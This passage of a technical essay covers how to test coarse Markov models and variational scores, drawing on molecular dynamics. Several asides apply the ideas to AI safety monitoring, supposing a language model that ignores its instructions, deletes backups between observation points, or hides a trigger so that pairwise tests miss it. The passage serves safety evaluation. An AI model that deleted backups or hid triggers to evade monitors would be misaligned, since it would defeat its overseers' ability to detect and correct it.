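At a lag of one step, the paired model makes the slowest process look twice as fast as it is. The reason is that the imbalance varies gradually from site to site, while the pairs allow only one value for both of their members. The best staircase of four values captures 96.2% of the pattern, measured by its squared size. After the first few steps, the eigenvalue of the coarse matrix is about $0.962\times0.949^{\tau}$, where 0.949 is the true eigenvalue for one step. Taking logarithms gives, for the estimated timescale $\hat t$,

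$$\frac{1}{\hat t(\tau)}\approx\frac{1}{19.2}+\frac{0.039}{\tau}$$

The grouping loses 3.8% of the pattern at every lag, whether 5 steps or 50. A model with a short lag repeats that loss more often over a given time, so its imbalance fades too fast.

The same holds for molecules in general. According to *Projected and Hidden Markov Models for calculating kinetics and metastable states* (Noé, Wu and colleagues, 2013), timescales estimated from grouped states at equilibrium are always too short if there is enough data, and the error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\tau$, so doubling the lag $\tau$ only halves it.

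The direction of this error matters for safety. If a language model sometimes enters a regime in which it ignores its instructions, a coarse model whose implied timescales are too short would underestimate how long those episodes last. The guarantee of Noé and colleagues assumes equilibrium, so a coarse model of a language model could also overestimate their length.

### How modellers read the plateau

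Modellers plot the implied timescales against the lag and look for the point where the curves level out. As Husic and Pande (2017) describe in *MSM lag time cannot be used for variational model selection*, modellers usually then assume that the labels are Markovian at every lag beyond that point and use the shortest such lag, because it gives the finest resolution in time. That lag might be 50 nanoseconds for protein folding and on the order of femtoseconds for the motion of electrons.

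They also criticise this habit. They think a researcher should choose the lag in advance, because it determines which events the model can describe, and then look for the best states at that lag. In the roundtable by Zuckerman and colleagues, Gregory Bowman writes that he uses the plot to choose a lag and to do a first check on the model. He is "not super picky" about it, and says his group mostly uses it to weed out really bad models.

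A plateau is useful only if it begins at a lag shorter than the timescale. At longer lags, most of the process is over within a single lag, and a finite data set contains little signal for estimating the rest. Modellers often shade this part of the plot and ignore it. In the eight-site chain, the estimate comes within 3% of the true value only at a lag of about 25 steps, which is longer than the process's timescale of 19.2 steps. At 50 steps, only about 7% of the original imbalance remains. The last two rows of the table look like a plateau, but with real data they would be too noisy to use.

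With better-chosen states, the implied timescales can plateau at a shorter lag. Prinz and colleagues simulated a particle that diffuses between two valleys separated by a barrier. To get the slowest timescale right to within 3%, two states divided at the barrier needed a lag of about 2,000 steps, ten states of equal width needed about 1,500, and six states with most of the boundaries close to the barrier needed about 500.

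They also used three clustering methods to group the shapes of a small peptide into between 10 and 1,000 clusters. At long lags, all the resulting models gave roughly the same two slowest timescales, 25 and 10 nanoseconds. This agreement is better evidence than one flat curve, since it would be odd for so many different groupings to be wrong by the same amount. A researcher who labels chains of thought could similarly check whether different labelling schemes give the same timescales.

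### What a long lag hides

A longer lag reduces the effect of memory, but it also removes events from the model. Aristoff and colleagues point out that the transition matrix records only where a trajectory is at the end of each lag, not where it goes in between.

The eight-site chain shows how much this can matter. Suppose the particle starts in {1,2}, on either site with equal probability. After 20 steps, it is in {7,8} with probability 11%, and a matrix with a lag of 20 steps gives exactly this figure. But the probability that it visits {7,8} at some point in those 20 steps is 18%. If {7,8} stood for a harmful state, the person responsible for the system would want to know the probability of any visit.

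A lag of 20 sentences would have the same defect for a language model. A model that plans, deletes the backups and returns to planning within one lag would produce the same pair of labels as a model that planned throughout. A safety claim about whether something ever happens needs either a lag short enough to record it or a separate count of every visit to the relevant state.

In a roundtable, Daniel Zuckerman and colleagues disagree about whether long lags are worth this drawback. Zuckerman notes that some protein models use lags of around 100 nanoseconds, and argues for short lags so that a model doesn't skip important steps in the mechanism. The concluding remarks suggest that methods that track memory may describe slow behaviour better than longer lags do.

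### Why a plateau isn't enough

Even if the implied timescales level off early, the labels may not be Markovian. Prinz and colleagues point out that memoryless dynamics imply constant timescales, but constant timescales don't imply memoryless dynamics, because the eigenvectors must also stay constant. An eigenvector describes which states have too much probability and which have too little, and its eigenvalue determines how fast that pattern decays.

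For a molecule with three shapes, A, B and C, the slowest process in the 10-nanosecond matrix could in principle be exchange between A and the other two shapes, while the slowest process in the 20-nanosecond matrix is exchange between C and the other two. If both processes had the same timescale, the plot would be flat, but squaring the first matrix would not give the second. A prediction about shape C made from the first matrix could then be badly wrong. To detect this mismatch, the modeller has to compare the matrices themselves.

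### The Chapman–Kolmogorov test

The Chapman–Kolmogorov equation says that, for a process with the Markov property, one can calculate the probabilities for a long interval by chaining together the probabilities for shorter ones. With a fixed rule, this gives the test

$$T(k\tau)\approx T(\tau)^k$$

The right side is the model's prediction. The left side comes from counting transitions over $k$ lag times directly in the same data. The two should agree to within sampling error.

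The paired chain already fails at two steps. A particle starts in {1,2}, again on either site with equal probability. Under the coarse matrix, it can be in {1,2} two steps later either by staying both times, with probability $5/6\times5/6$, or by leaving and returning, with probability $1/6\times1/6$. These add up to 26/36, or 13/18, but the true probability is 14/18.

Half of the missing 1/18 comes from particles that leave and return, and half from particles that stay both times. The coarse matrix underestimates both because it assumes an even split between the two sites of a pair at the start of every step.

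Over more steps, the gap first widens and then closes:

| Steps after starting in {1,2} | Prediction with lag 1 | Prediction with lag 5 | True probability of being in {1,2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 72.2% | – | 77.8% |
| **5** | 53.9% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| **10** | 40.7% | 50.5% | 51.8% |
| **20** | 30.5% | 38.1% | 39.8% |
| **50** | 25.3% | 27.1% | 28.0% |
| **100** | 25.0% | 25.1% | 25.2% |

The model with a lag of five steps is exact at five steps because its matrix comes from that interval. At 100 steps both models are nearly right, even though one of them is poor, because the particle's starting point by then has almost no effect on where it is, and every group has a probability close to 25%. Prinz and colleagues warn that the test is informative only for intervals longer than one lag and shorter than the time the whole system takes to relax. A researcher who reports a single comparison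 can make a poor model pass by choosing a long enough interval.

### Chosen sets and error bars

A model with 1,000 states has a million transition probabilities, most of them estimated from few or no transitions. Prinz and colleagues therefore recommend testing a few sets of states that matter, such as all the folded shapes of a protein. For a chosen set $A$, the modeller starts from the model's stationary distribution $\pi$ restricted to that set:

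$$w_i=\frac{\pi_i}{\sum_{j\in A}\pi_j}\quad\text{for }i\text{ in }A,\qquad w_i=0\text{ otherwise}$$

The model's probability of being in $A$ again after $k$ lag times is

$$p_{\text{model}}(k)=\sum_{j\in A}\bigl[w^{\top}T(\tau)^k\bigr]_j$$

The corresponding probability in the data uses the counts $c_{ij}(k\tau)$ of transitions over the full interval:

$$p_{\text{data}}(k)=\sum_{i\in A}w_i\,\frac{\sum_{j\in A}c_{ij}(k\tau)}{\sum_{j}c_{ij}(k\tau)}$$

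The two will never agree exactly, because the data are finite. Prinz and colleagues give the standard error of the observed probability as

$$\varepsilon(k)=\sqrt{\frac{k\,p_{\text{data}}(k)\,[1-p_{\text{data}}(k)]}{\sum_{i\in A}\sum_j c_{ij}(k\tau)}}$$

The factor $k$ widens the error bar for long intervals. Without it the bar would be too narrow, because neighbouring counting windows overlap and share much of their data. The model passes for set $A$ if the two curves agree within the errors at every time with data. They advise against comparing only one lag with two, because a small error at short times may grow at longer ones.

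On a million-step trajectory of the two-valley particle, the two-state model failed at a lag of 100 steps, gave good results at 500, and was excellent at 2,000. The six-state model was within the error bars even at 100. The six most long-lived sets of shapes in the peptide model all passed at a lag of 2 nanoseconds.

### Testing predictions instead of the Markov property

Several earlier groups looked for a reliable test of whether grouped molecular dynamics are Markovian. Prinz and colleagues call that concept problematic, formally and practically, and instead propose measuring how well the model reproduces the observed dynamics.

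This preference is reasonable because grouping almost always creates some memory, so with enough data a strict test would reject nearly every model, including useful ones. The modeller also couldn't learn the size of the error from a rejection. Finally, the error bound of Prinz and colleagues implies that a model can be accurate about slow processes even if its labels have some memory, as long as its states follow the slow patterns closely.

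This suits safety claims, which are also about particular predictions. Suppose someone claims that fewer than one run in a thousand goes from planning to deletion within 20 sentences. The relevant test compares the predicted and observed shares of such runs, with an error bar narrow enough to distinguish one in a thousand from, say, one in two hundred. The claim may be false even if the model passes for every pair of common states, and a failure for an unrelated pair doesn't necessarily refute it.

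### When the rule changes at each step

For a network's layers, the prediction is a product of separate matrices $p_\ell$, one for each step $\ell$, so the test becomes

$$p_{\ell\to\ell+k}\approx p_\ell\,p_{\ell+1}\cdots p_{\ell+k-1}$$

The left side comes from each input's labels at layers $\ell$ and $\ell+k$, and the right side from its labels at neighbouring layers. Researchers should use the same mix of inputs for both sides, because a difference between the inputs could otherwise look like memory.

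The marker that moves around a ring in alternating directions fails the ordinary test but passes this one. So if labels for chains of thought fail the ordinary test, researchers should try separate matrices for early and late sentences before concluding that the labels have memory.

### A rejection: clouds over the Arctic

Researchers outside chemistry also use both tests. In *Arctic bimodality reflects enhanced variability in the clear-cloudy transition rather than bistability*, Omanovic, van Hooft and colleagues (2026) studied 15 winters of radiation measurements from Ny-Ålesund in Svalbard. They measured the ratio of downward to upward infrared radiation, which is high under cloud and lower under a clear sky. They wanted to model how this ratio changes with an equation that assumes no memory, so they first divided its range into 100 states and applied both tests to those states.

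The implied timescales levelled off at a lag of 10 minutes, with the slowest at about 700 minutes, which on its own would suggest that a 10-minute lag was long enough. But in the Chapman–Kolmogorov test, the predicted and observed probabilities of staying in a state agreed for only 39 of the 100 states, those in the middle of the range. The predictions were far off for the clearest and cloudiest conditions. Omanovic and colleagues suggest that strong random fluctuations in the middle of the range erase the effect of past states more quickly there.

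They kept the model but drew their main conclusions from the middle region. The memory they left out still had a visible effect. The correlation between earlier and later values took about 24 hours to fall to 37% in the measurements, compared with about 11 hours in the model. Sampling the data more coarsely reduced the memory further but made the equation's other assumptions less accurate.

An average over all 100 states would have hidden this pattern. The same could happen if a description of a language model works well for ordinary planning and checking but fails for the few unusual states from which harm is most likely. A safety argument therefore needs separate test results for those states.

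### Passing because the model says little

A model can pass the Chapman–Kolmogorov test because it barely uses the present state. In the extreme case, a model with only one state always predicts that the system will be in that state, and is always correct.

Rovirosa and Schmolze (2026), in *Learning Time-Inhomogeneous Markov Dynamics in Financial Time Series via Neural Parameterization*, give a less obvious example. They sorted the daily returns of one bank's shares into 55 states and trained a neural network to produce a transition matrix for each day from that day's return and other market data. As a baseline, they trained a second network on the other market data alone. They then multiplied the matrices for five successive days and compared the product with a direct five-day-ahead forecast. They measured the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability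 distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

| Model | Mean discrepancy over five days |
|---|---|
| **Uses the present state** | 0.140 |
| **Ignores the present state** | 0.022 |

The baseline did about six times better because its forecast doesn't depend on the state, so every row of its matrix is the same. Multiplying any transition matrix by a matrix with identical rows returns the second matrix, so the product of the five matrices is the one-day-ahead forecast for the last day. The test then only checks whether this forecast is similar to the one made five days ahead, which it will be if both are close to the long-run average.

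The network that used the present state predicted the next day's return slightly worse than the long-run frequencies did, so the study does not cleanly contrast a good model with an uninformative one. The discrepancy includes training error as well as memory, because both sides of the comparison came from trained networks rather than counts.

A low discrepancy can also be a good sign. In a follow-up on ten US bank stocks, *Inspectable Neural Markov Models for Non-Stationary Time Series* (Rovirosa and Schmolze, 2026) compared a state defined by the daily return with one defined by how much the price had fluctuated over the previous 21 trading days. Using the 21-day fluctuation lowered the average discrepancy from 0.0657 to 0.0620 and improved next-day predictions for nine of the ten stocks. Researchers need to report how well a model predicts, as well as how consistent it is, to distinguish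 such an improvement from a model that passes the test but predicts poorly.

### Passing because there is little data

When error bars are wide, almost any model passes the test. In the eight-site chain, the model with a lag of one step is off by 5.6 percentage points at two steps. With 100 independent runs that start in {1,2}, the standard error is 4.2 points, so the gap could easily be noise. With 1,000 runs, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the model clearly fails. The model with a lag of five steps is off by only 1.7 points at 20 steps, and rejecting it with confidence would take closer to 10,000 runs.

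The problem is worse for rare transitions. Suppose "checking" leads to deletion once in 10,000 cases, and a researcher has 1,000 cases. The data will most likely contain no deletions, so the model will predict none, which matches the data perfectly. The usual formula for the standard error also gives zero, because it multiplies by the observed probability. Yet 1,000 cases without a deletion are compatible with any rate up to about 3 in 1,000. Researchers should therefore report, along with a test result, the smallest error that the data could have revealed.

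### A pass with plenty of data and a wrong answer

Large samples do not remove the problem. Biedermann and Heuer (2018), in *Exploring the free energy gain of phase separation via Markov State Modeling*, built a Markov state model of a simple mixture that separates like oil and water. They placed equal numbers of two kinds of particle on a square grid and let pairs swap places at random, favouring arrangements in which like particles sit together. The coarse state was half the number of unlike neighbours, which also fixes the energy. They repeated the analysis on ten independent data sets, each with 500 long and 25,000 short trajectories, to make sampling error negligible.

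Both tests gave excellent results on the smallest grid, which had six by six squares. The nine slowest timescales were nearly constant over lags of up to 100 steps, and the predicted probabilities of staying in a state or moving to a neighbouring one matched the simulations.

But when they used the model to calculate free energies, which depend on how much time the system spends in each state at equilibrium, the results differed significantly from those of an independent method. Biedermann and Heuer traced the bias to memory that neither test had detected, and identified the sparse connections between states as the likely cause. After working out the effect in a five-state model, they changed how they counted transitions and got much better estimates.

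They noticed the error only because they had an independent answer to compare with. Their tests had focused on common transitions, partly to avoid comparing very small numbers, but free energies depend on the whole range of states. Anyone using a coarse model to support a safety claim should check the quantity in the claim directly wherever possible, even if the model has passed general tests.

### Memory that no pair of times reveals

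Better data or a better choice of comparison could have exposed the problems described so far. William Feller's *Non-Markovian Processes with the Semigroup Property* (1959) describes a process that has memory and still satisfies the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation exactly, so testing that equation cannot reveal the memory, even with better data or a different comparison.

His example is a sequence of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, generated in independent groups of three. Each group is equally likely to be any of nine triples: the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3, or one of the numbers repeated three times. Any two numbers in a triple are independent, but together they determine the third. *On positively divisible non-Markovian processes* (2024) shows that when the second number is 1, the third is never 2 if the first was 1, and always 2 if the first was 3.

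In a version with bits, two tosses of a fair coin give the first two bits, and the third is their exclusive-or, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Each later block of three bits is made the same way from two new tosses. An observer sees only one long string and doesn't know where the blocks begin.

Any two bits in the string are independent, however far apart they are. The transition matrix is therefore the same at every lag:

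$$T(\tau)=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/2\\1/2&1/2\end{pmatrix}=T(\tau)^k$$

The Chapman–Kolmogorov equation holds exactly, for every $k$ and with unlimited data. At every lag, the eigenvalue other than 1 is zero, so the implied timescale is zero too, as it would be for a string of coin tosses.

Yet the string is predictable. Take the exclusive-or of the last two bits as a guess for the next one. One time in three, the next bit is the last of its block and the guess is certain to be right. The other two times, the next bit is a fresh coin toss and the guess is right half the time. The overall success rate is

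$$\tfrac13\times1+\tfrac23\times\tfrac12=\tfrac23$$

Someone who watches for longer can make even better predictions. The rule never fails at one of the three possible positions, so a few dozen bits are usually enough to find where the blocks begin. From then on, the observer knows every third bit in advance.

The two tests miss this because they only compare the labels at two times, and the memory here is detectable only from the labels at three times together. The exclusive-or is an extreme case, since most rules that depend on two earlier events also affect the pairs. But a trained network can compute an exclusive-or, and a system designed to hide a trigger could use one. If a language model deleted the backups only after a particular combination of earlier steps, tests on pairs of labels might show little or nothing unusual.

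### Tests that use longer histories

The remedy is to ask directly whether earlier labels improve the prediction. The simplest such test splits the transitions out of each state according to the label before it, and compares

$$P(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t,\,Y_{t-1})\quad\text{with}\quad P(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t)$$

If the labels have the Markov property, the probability of the next label given the present one stays the same when the earlier labels are also known. In the string of bits, the next bit is 0 with probability 1/2 whatever the present bit is. But it is 0 with probability 2/3 after two zeros and 1/3 after a zero and then a one, so the sequence has memory. Once the present bit is known, the previous bit adds about 0.08 bits of information about the next one, whereas it would add none in a memoryless sequence.

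For the eight-site chain, comparing particles by the side they entered from is also more sensitive than the Chapman–Kolmogorov test. Particles that have just entered {3,4} from opposite sides differ by 33 percentage points in their chance of moving to {1,2}, while the gap in the Chapman–Kolmogorov test is 5.6 points at two steps.

*Towards Markov-State Holography* (2025) extends the idea to longer histories and later times. For a given present state, it plots a histogram of the probabilities of reaching a chosen future state after each possible history. If the history makes no difference, the histogram has a single spike. A spread shows that the detailed states inside the present coarse state have different futures. A single spike doesn't prove that the state is free of memory, but checking several steps ahead as well as the next can strengthen the case that it is.

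With real data, the probabilities will differ somewhat between histories by chance. To estimate how much, a researcher can simulate many memoryless sequences from the fitted matrix, each as long as the real one, and apply the same test to them. If the differences are clearly larger in the real sequence than in the simulated ones, it is reasonable to conclude that the real sequence has memory.

Testing longer histories takes far more data, because five labels give 25 possible histories of length two and 3,125 of length five. No fixed length is enough to detect memory in every process. For example, if each block contains ten random bits followed by one bit that makes the number of ones even, a test that uses fewer than ten past bits cannot distinguish the sequence from random bits.

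If a description fails, the modeller can look for better states or keep the memory in the model. Noé and colleagues use a hidden Markov model, in which the system moves without memory between hidden states, and each hidden state produces the visible labels with its own probabilities. They prove that, for a molecule with a few long-lived states and rarely occupied regions between them, such a model can describe the slow dynamics even if the visible states are poorly chosen. To check the model, the modeller must compare the timescales it predicts for the visible labels with those estimated directly at several lags. The regimes that Harrasse and colleagues fitted to chains of thought are hidden states of this kind.

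Researchers who study neural networks can also run a test that is unavailable to chemists who have only a recorded sequence of labels. They can train one predictor on the present label alone and another on the full text or the activations, then compare how well each predicts the next label on new runs. If the second predictor does better, the grouping has discarded information that helps predict the next label, even if the earlier labels contain no trace of it. If it does no better, it may have failed to find the relevant detail. For example, a simple predictor might miss that the next label depends on an exclusive-or of two distant words.

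## Variational scores for comparing coarse models

A chemist can group the same simulation data into coarse states in hundreds of ways, and several of the resulting models may pass the implied-timescale and Chapman–Kolmogorov tests. To choose between them, the chemist can use a variational score, which is higher when a model's coarse variables capture more of the system's predictable behaviour. Low prediction error alone doesn't show that a model is good, because a model with a single state never makes an error, as Mardt, Pasquali and colleagues (2017) point out in *VAMPnets for deep learning of molecular kinetics*.

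### The variational principle

Take any function $f$ of a molecule's detailed state, such as the distance between its two ends, and rescale it to have mean zero and variance one. Its autocorrelation is the correlation between its value now and its value one lag time later. A function that changes slowly has an autocorrelation close to 1.

Noé and Nüske's principle limits how high the autocorrelation can go. For a molecule at equilibrium, any such function is a mixture of the patterns $\psi_i$ that the true dynamics shrink by the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ over one lag time:

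$$f=\sum_{i\ge 2}a_i\psi_i,\qquad \sum_{i\ge 2}a_i^2=1$$

The pattern with $i=1$ is the constant function, which has eigenvalue 1 and drops out because $f$ has mean zero. Since the patterns are uncorrelated with one another, the autocorrelation is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)f(x_{t+\tau})]=\sum_{i\ge 2}a_i^2\lambda_i\le\lambda_2$$

This is a weighted average of the true eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the largest one. It equals the largest only if the function puts all its weight on the slowest pattern. A poor guess at that pattern therefore always makes the process look faster than it is.

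The same argument works for $m$ functions if they are uncorrelated with one another. Their weights on the true patterns add up to $m$, and no pattern can receive a total of more than 1. The sum of their autocorrelations is largest when each of the $m$ slowest patterns receives a weight of 1, so it is at most $\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_m$.

McGibbon and Pande (2014), in *Variational cross-validation of slow dynamical modes in molecular kinetics*, turned this sum into a score for whole models, the generalized matrix Rayleigh quotient (GMRQ). A modeller starts with a set of basis functions. In a Markov state model, each coarse state supplies one, which equals 1 inside the state and 0 outside. Let $C$ hold the average products of basis functions one lag time apart, $S$ their average products at the same time, and $A$ the weights that mix them into $m$ trial functions. The score is

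$$\mathcal R(A)=\operatorname{Tr}\!\left[A^{\top}CA\,(A^{\top}SA)^{-1}\right]\le\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i$$

The inverse ensures that multiplying a function by ten or including it twice does not raise the score. With the best choice of $A$, the score of a Markov state model is the sum of the $m$ largest eigenvalues of its transition matrix.

The chain of eight sites can serve as a test case because its true eigenvalues are known. The table uses a lag of one step and compares the grouping into neighbouring pairs with another division into four groups, which has large groups at the ends and single sites in the middle.

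| Groups | Score, $m=2$ | Score, $m=3$ | Slowest timescale (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **{1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8}** | 1.902 | 2.569 | 9.7 |
| **{1,2,3}, {4}, {5}, {6,7,8}** | 1.929 | 2.484 | 13.5 |
| **All eight sites separate (the upper bound)** | 1.949 | 2.754 | 19.2 |

For $m=2$, which counts the constant function and the slowest process, the uneven grouping scores higher. It has small groups at the middle of the row, where particles cross from one half to the other, so it tracks that crossing more closely. For $m=3$, the pairs score higher because they better represent the next process, which evens out a difference between the ends of the row and its middle. Which grouping is better therefore depends on which processes the modeller wants to predict.

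### Scores for systems out of equilibrium

The GMRQ requires detailed balance, which McGibbon and Pande impose on their data and which a language model generally lacks. *Variational approach for learning Markov processes from time series data* (Wu and Noé, 2017) removes this requirement. Its variational approach for Markov processes (VAMP) allows one set of functions for the present and another for the future, and measures how strongly the two sets can correlate.

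The calculation uses three matrices of average products. $C_{00}$ compares the basis functions with one another at the start of each window, $C_{11}$ does so at the end, and $C_{01}$ compares the start with the end. They combine into

$$\bar K=C_{00}^{-1/2}\,C_{01}\,C_{11}^{-1/2}$$

The singular values of this matrix, $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, replace the eigenvalues. The largest is always 1 and belongs to the constant function. The next is the highest correlation that any mixture of the basis functions now can have with any mixture of them one lag later, and so on down the list, with each new mixture uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The VAMP-$r$ score adds up powers of the $k$ largest:

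$$\text{VAMP-}r=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^{\,r}$$

VAMP-1 is the sum of the singular values, and VAMP-2 is the sum of their squares. For a molecule in detailed balance with no negative eigenvalues, VAMP-1 has the same upper bound as the GMRQ.

The invented protein shows the arithmetic. Dividing its table of counts by the total of 3,000 windows gives $C_{01}$, and the shares of closed and open windows, 2/3 and 1/3, fill the diagonals of $C_{00}$ and $C_{11}$. So

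$$\bar K=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.071\\0.071&0.90\end{pmatrix},\qquad \sigma_1=1,\quad\sigma_2=0.85$$

VAMP-1 is 1.85 and VAMP-2 is $1+0.85^2$, or about 1.72. The 0.85 is also the eigenvalue of the protein's transition matrix.

Wu and Noé recommend VAMP-2 for training because it is tied directly to the model's error. Boshoff, Klus and Peitz (2025), in *Bayesian Transfer Operators in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, arrive at it by another route: when they choose between models with Bayesian statistics, the part of their criterion that measures fit to the data is VAMP-2. Wu and Noé also define a third score, VAMP-E, as an unknown constant minus the model's squared error. If the model's functions keep their scale and remain uncorrelated on new data, it is

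$$\text{VAMP-E}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(2s_ic_i-s_i^2\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the singular value the model predicts and $c_i$ is the correlation found in the data. On the data used to build the model, $s_i$ and $c_i$ are equal, so VAMP-E equals VAMP-2. On new data, the two scores differ. Suppose a model predicts a singular value of 0.6 for a process, but the new data show a correlation of only 0.1. VAMP-2 still rises by 0.01, whereas VAMP-E falls by 0.24 because it penalises a model for predicting processes that aren't in the data.

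### Why finite data break the bound

The bound holds for exact averages, but with a finite data set the modeller picks the functions whose correlations are highest in that sample, and some of those correlations are high by chance. In the extreme case, every stored frame has its own coarse state, so each state occurs once and has exactly one successor in the data. Every singular value is then 1 and the score is perfect, but the model gives no information about any other trajectory. A researcher could get the same useless result from a language model by giving every distinct text its own label.

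McGibbon and Pande measured the effect on a particle moving at random between two valleys. They ran ten simulations of 100,000 steps each and saved the position every 100 steps, which gave about 10,000 positions and roughly 94 crossings. The true slowest timescale was about 7,115 steps. They divided the range into equal intervals, varied the number of intervals, and scored two processes, one of them the constant function, at a lag of 100 steps. The timescale implies an exact score of 1.986.

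The score on the data used to build the models rose with every increase in the number of states, and beyond 200 states it exceeded the exact value. Models with more than 200 states predicted dynamics slower than the real dynamics, which the variational principle rules out when data are unlimited. A matrix for 200 states has 40,000 entries, about four times the number of saved positions.

The remedy is cross-validation, which McGibbon and Pande carried out in these steps:

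1. Split the trajectories into five equal parts.
2. Use four parts to define the coarse states and find the best trial functions.
3. Keep both fixed and compute their score on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until each part has served once as the test, and average the five scores.

The cross-validated score rose up to 61 states and then fell. Wu and Noé found the same pattern with VAMP-E on a different one-dimensional system, where they could also calculate each model's exact score. The training score kept rising as they added basis functions, but the cross-validated and exact scores both peaked at 33 functions.

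McGibbon and Pande then compared eight ways of clustering the shapes of a small peptide, using between 10 and 500 states. The training scores rose with the number of states for all eight methods, while the test scores tended to peak and then decline. The best results came from clustering the peptide's backbone angles into 50 to 200 states, with each cluster's centre at the average of its members. An algorithm that picks outlying shapes as centres did badly with every distance measure.

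Cross-validation protects only against noise that differs between the parts. If all the parts lack some behaviour, the score does not measure it. For a language model, the parts should contain different prompts, because a coarse model could score well by memorising a prompt that has near-copies on both sides of the split.

### What must stay fixed

Two models' scores are comparable only if both models approximate the same thing. Husic and Pande therefore insist that the modeller fix the lag time and the number of processes before comparing scores. The protein's slow process has an eigenvalue of 0.85 at a lag of 10 nanoseconds and 0.98 at 1 nanosecond. The shorter lag gets the higher score even though the process is the same, so a search allowed to vary the lag would pick the shortest one.

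Adding a process with a positive eigenvalue or singular value also raises the GMRQ or VAMP-$r$. In the eight-site chain, moving from two processes to three reversed the ranking. But a false process can lower VAMP-E, and Wu and Noé allow modellers to choose the number of processes by cross-validating it.

Every choice that defines the states can be optimised: the features, any transformation of them, the clustering algorithm and the number of clusters. Husic and Pande suggest alternating between searching for the best states and rechecking the lag.

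### A ranking without a pass mark

The upper bound depends on the true dynamics, which the modeller doesn't know. McGibbon and Pande needed the exact answer, which they had calculated for a simple system, to tell that their models with many states had overshot the bound. For a protein or a language model, a coarse model with a cross-validated score of 1.93 might be nearly perfect or leave out a good deal.

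A small gap in score can also accompany a large error in prediction. The uneven grouping of the eight-site chain scores within about 1% of the bound for $m=2$, but the slowest timescale it predicts is 30% too short. The timescale error is so much larger because the constant function adds 1 to every model's score, which makes the relative gap smaller, and because the logarithm in the timescale formula magnifies differences between eigenvalues close to 1.

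The winner of a comparison may therefore still be a poor model, so modellers test it further. Mardt and colleagues train neural networks to find the coarse states that maximise VAMP-2, then check the resulting models with implied timescales and the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. In a safety argument, showing that a description is the best of 500 establishes only that it scored better than the other 499.

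### Why the score fails for a forward pass

A network's forward pass, the computation that takes a text through the layers, is deterministic, which creates a difficulty for VAMP. The future function can be the answer to any yes-or-no question about the activations at layer 20. The present function can compute the same answer from the activations at layer 10 by running the network forward to layer 20. The two functions always agree, so their correlation is 1.

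This works for every question. Tian and Wu (2020) prove the general result in *Kernel Embedding based Variational Approach for Low-dimensional Approximation of Dynamical Systems*. In a deterministic system with unlimited independent future functions, any set of uncorrelated, rescaled future functions reaches the maximum score, provided that the present functions are free to match them. A division of layer 20 into "about to delete the backups" and "everything else" therefore gets the same score as a division by whether activation number 137 is positive.

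A researcher can restore differences between the scores by restricting the present functions, for example to the coarse labels at layer 10. The score then measures how well those labels predict the labels at layer 20, which is a sensible comparison. But if the present functions come from a trained neural network, a better network raises the score of every division of layer 20 towards the maximum. The ranking then depends partly on what was easy for that network to learn.

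Sampling tokens randomly doesn't fully remove the difficulty. If the detailed state is the whole text so far, each new state is the old one plus one token. Any fact about the old text, such as whether its third word was "please", can be read off the new text with certainty, so it too has a singular value of 1. With unrestricted functions, facts that the text merely stores would fill the top of the list at the scale of tokens.

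Tian and Wu propose a different score, KVAD, which measures the model's errors differently and stays finite for deterministic systems. Suppose the true next value lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and a model predicts a range of the same width centred on $c$. Once the two ranges no longer overlap, the error behind VAMP is the same however far apart they are. KVAD compares them using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two detailed states are, so its error grows smoothly as $c$ moves away from zero. The choice of kernel is fairly natural for particle positions but harder for activations, because two activation vectors that are close together may lead to quite different behaviour.

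### Linear masking

Even in a random system at a well-chosen lag, a coarse model can score highly while completely losing part of the system. Kozdoba and Mannor (2026) call this linear masking in *Score the Algebra, Not the Span*. It arises in systems made of several independent or nearly independent parts.

If two parts are independent, the product of a pattern of one and a pattern of the other is a pattern of the joint system, and its singular value is the product of their singular values. Two slow parts therefore produce many slow products. A model that keeps the $k$ highest-ranking patterns has to use one of its $k$ places for each of these products, even though they can all be computed from the states of the two parts.

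Kozdoba and Mannor built a simulated system with eight components. Two are slow particles that each hop between ten wells arranged in a ring. The other six are faster particles that each jump between two wells, so they behave like bits. Ten numbers describe the full state, two for each ring and one for each bit. Combining the ten patterns of one ring with the ten of the other gives 100 products, and the lowest singular value among them is about 0.71. The highest singular value of any pattern that involves a bit is about 0.56, so a model needs roughly 100 functions before it can include the first bit.

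They trained neural networks to maximise the VAMP score with various numbers of functions, then tried to predict each component's future from the learned functions. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of variation predicted, where zero means no better than guessing the average. With the full state as input, the average $R^2$ for the six bits was 0.26, which was the ceiling for predictions from the learned functions.

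| Representation | Average $R^2$ for the six bits |
|---|---|
| **80 functions, VAMP score** | −0.01 |
| **10 coordinates, alternative score** | 0.24–0.27 |
| **Full state** | 0.26 |

The bits began to appear only between 100 and 120 functions. Letting the components influence one another didn't change that threshold, although the rings then carried some indirect information about the bits. The two rings were predictable throughout, with an $R^2$ above 0.9, so a researcher could not have told from the results for the slow parts that six components were missing.

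One of their experiments is a particular problem for anyone who relies on the score. They mixed the ten numbers into 100 measurements and started a network from a general-purpose compression of those measurements. At its first checkpoint, the network held almost all the available information about the bits, with an $R^2$ of 0.244. As training continued, its score on held-out data improved steadily while the $R^2$ for the bits fell to −0.01, so cross-validation did not reveal the loss.

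The alternative score gives credit for everything that can be computed from the coordinates, including products. It measures how far the joint distribution of present and future is from what it would be if they were independent. For a finite list of coarse states, with $p_{ij}$ the share of windows that go from $i$ to $j$, and $p_i$ and $q_j$ the shares that start in $i$ and end in $j$, it is

$$1+\chi^2=\sum_{i,j}\frac{p_{ij}^2}{p_i\,q_j}$$

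For the invented protein, this comes to 1.72, the same as VAMP-2. The two are always equal for a finite list of states if VAMP-2 counts every process. They differ when a modeller keeps only the top $k$ processes, or when the coordinates are continuous and VAMP counts them only one by one.

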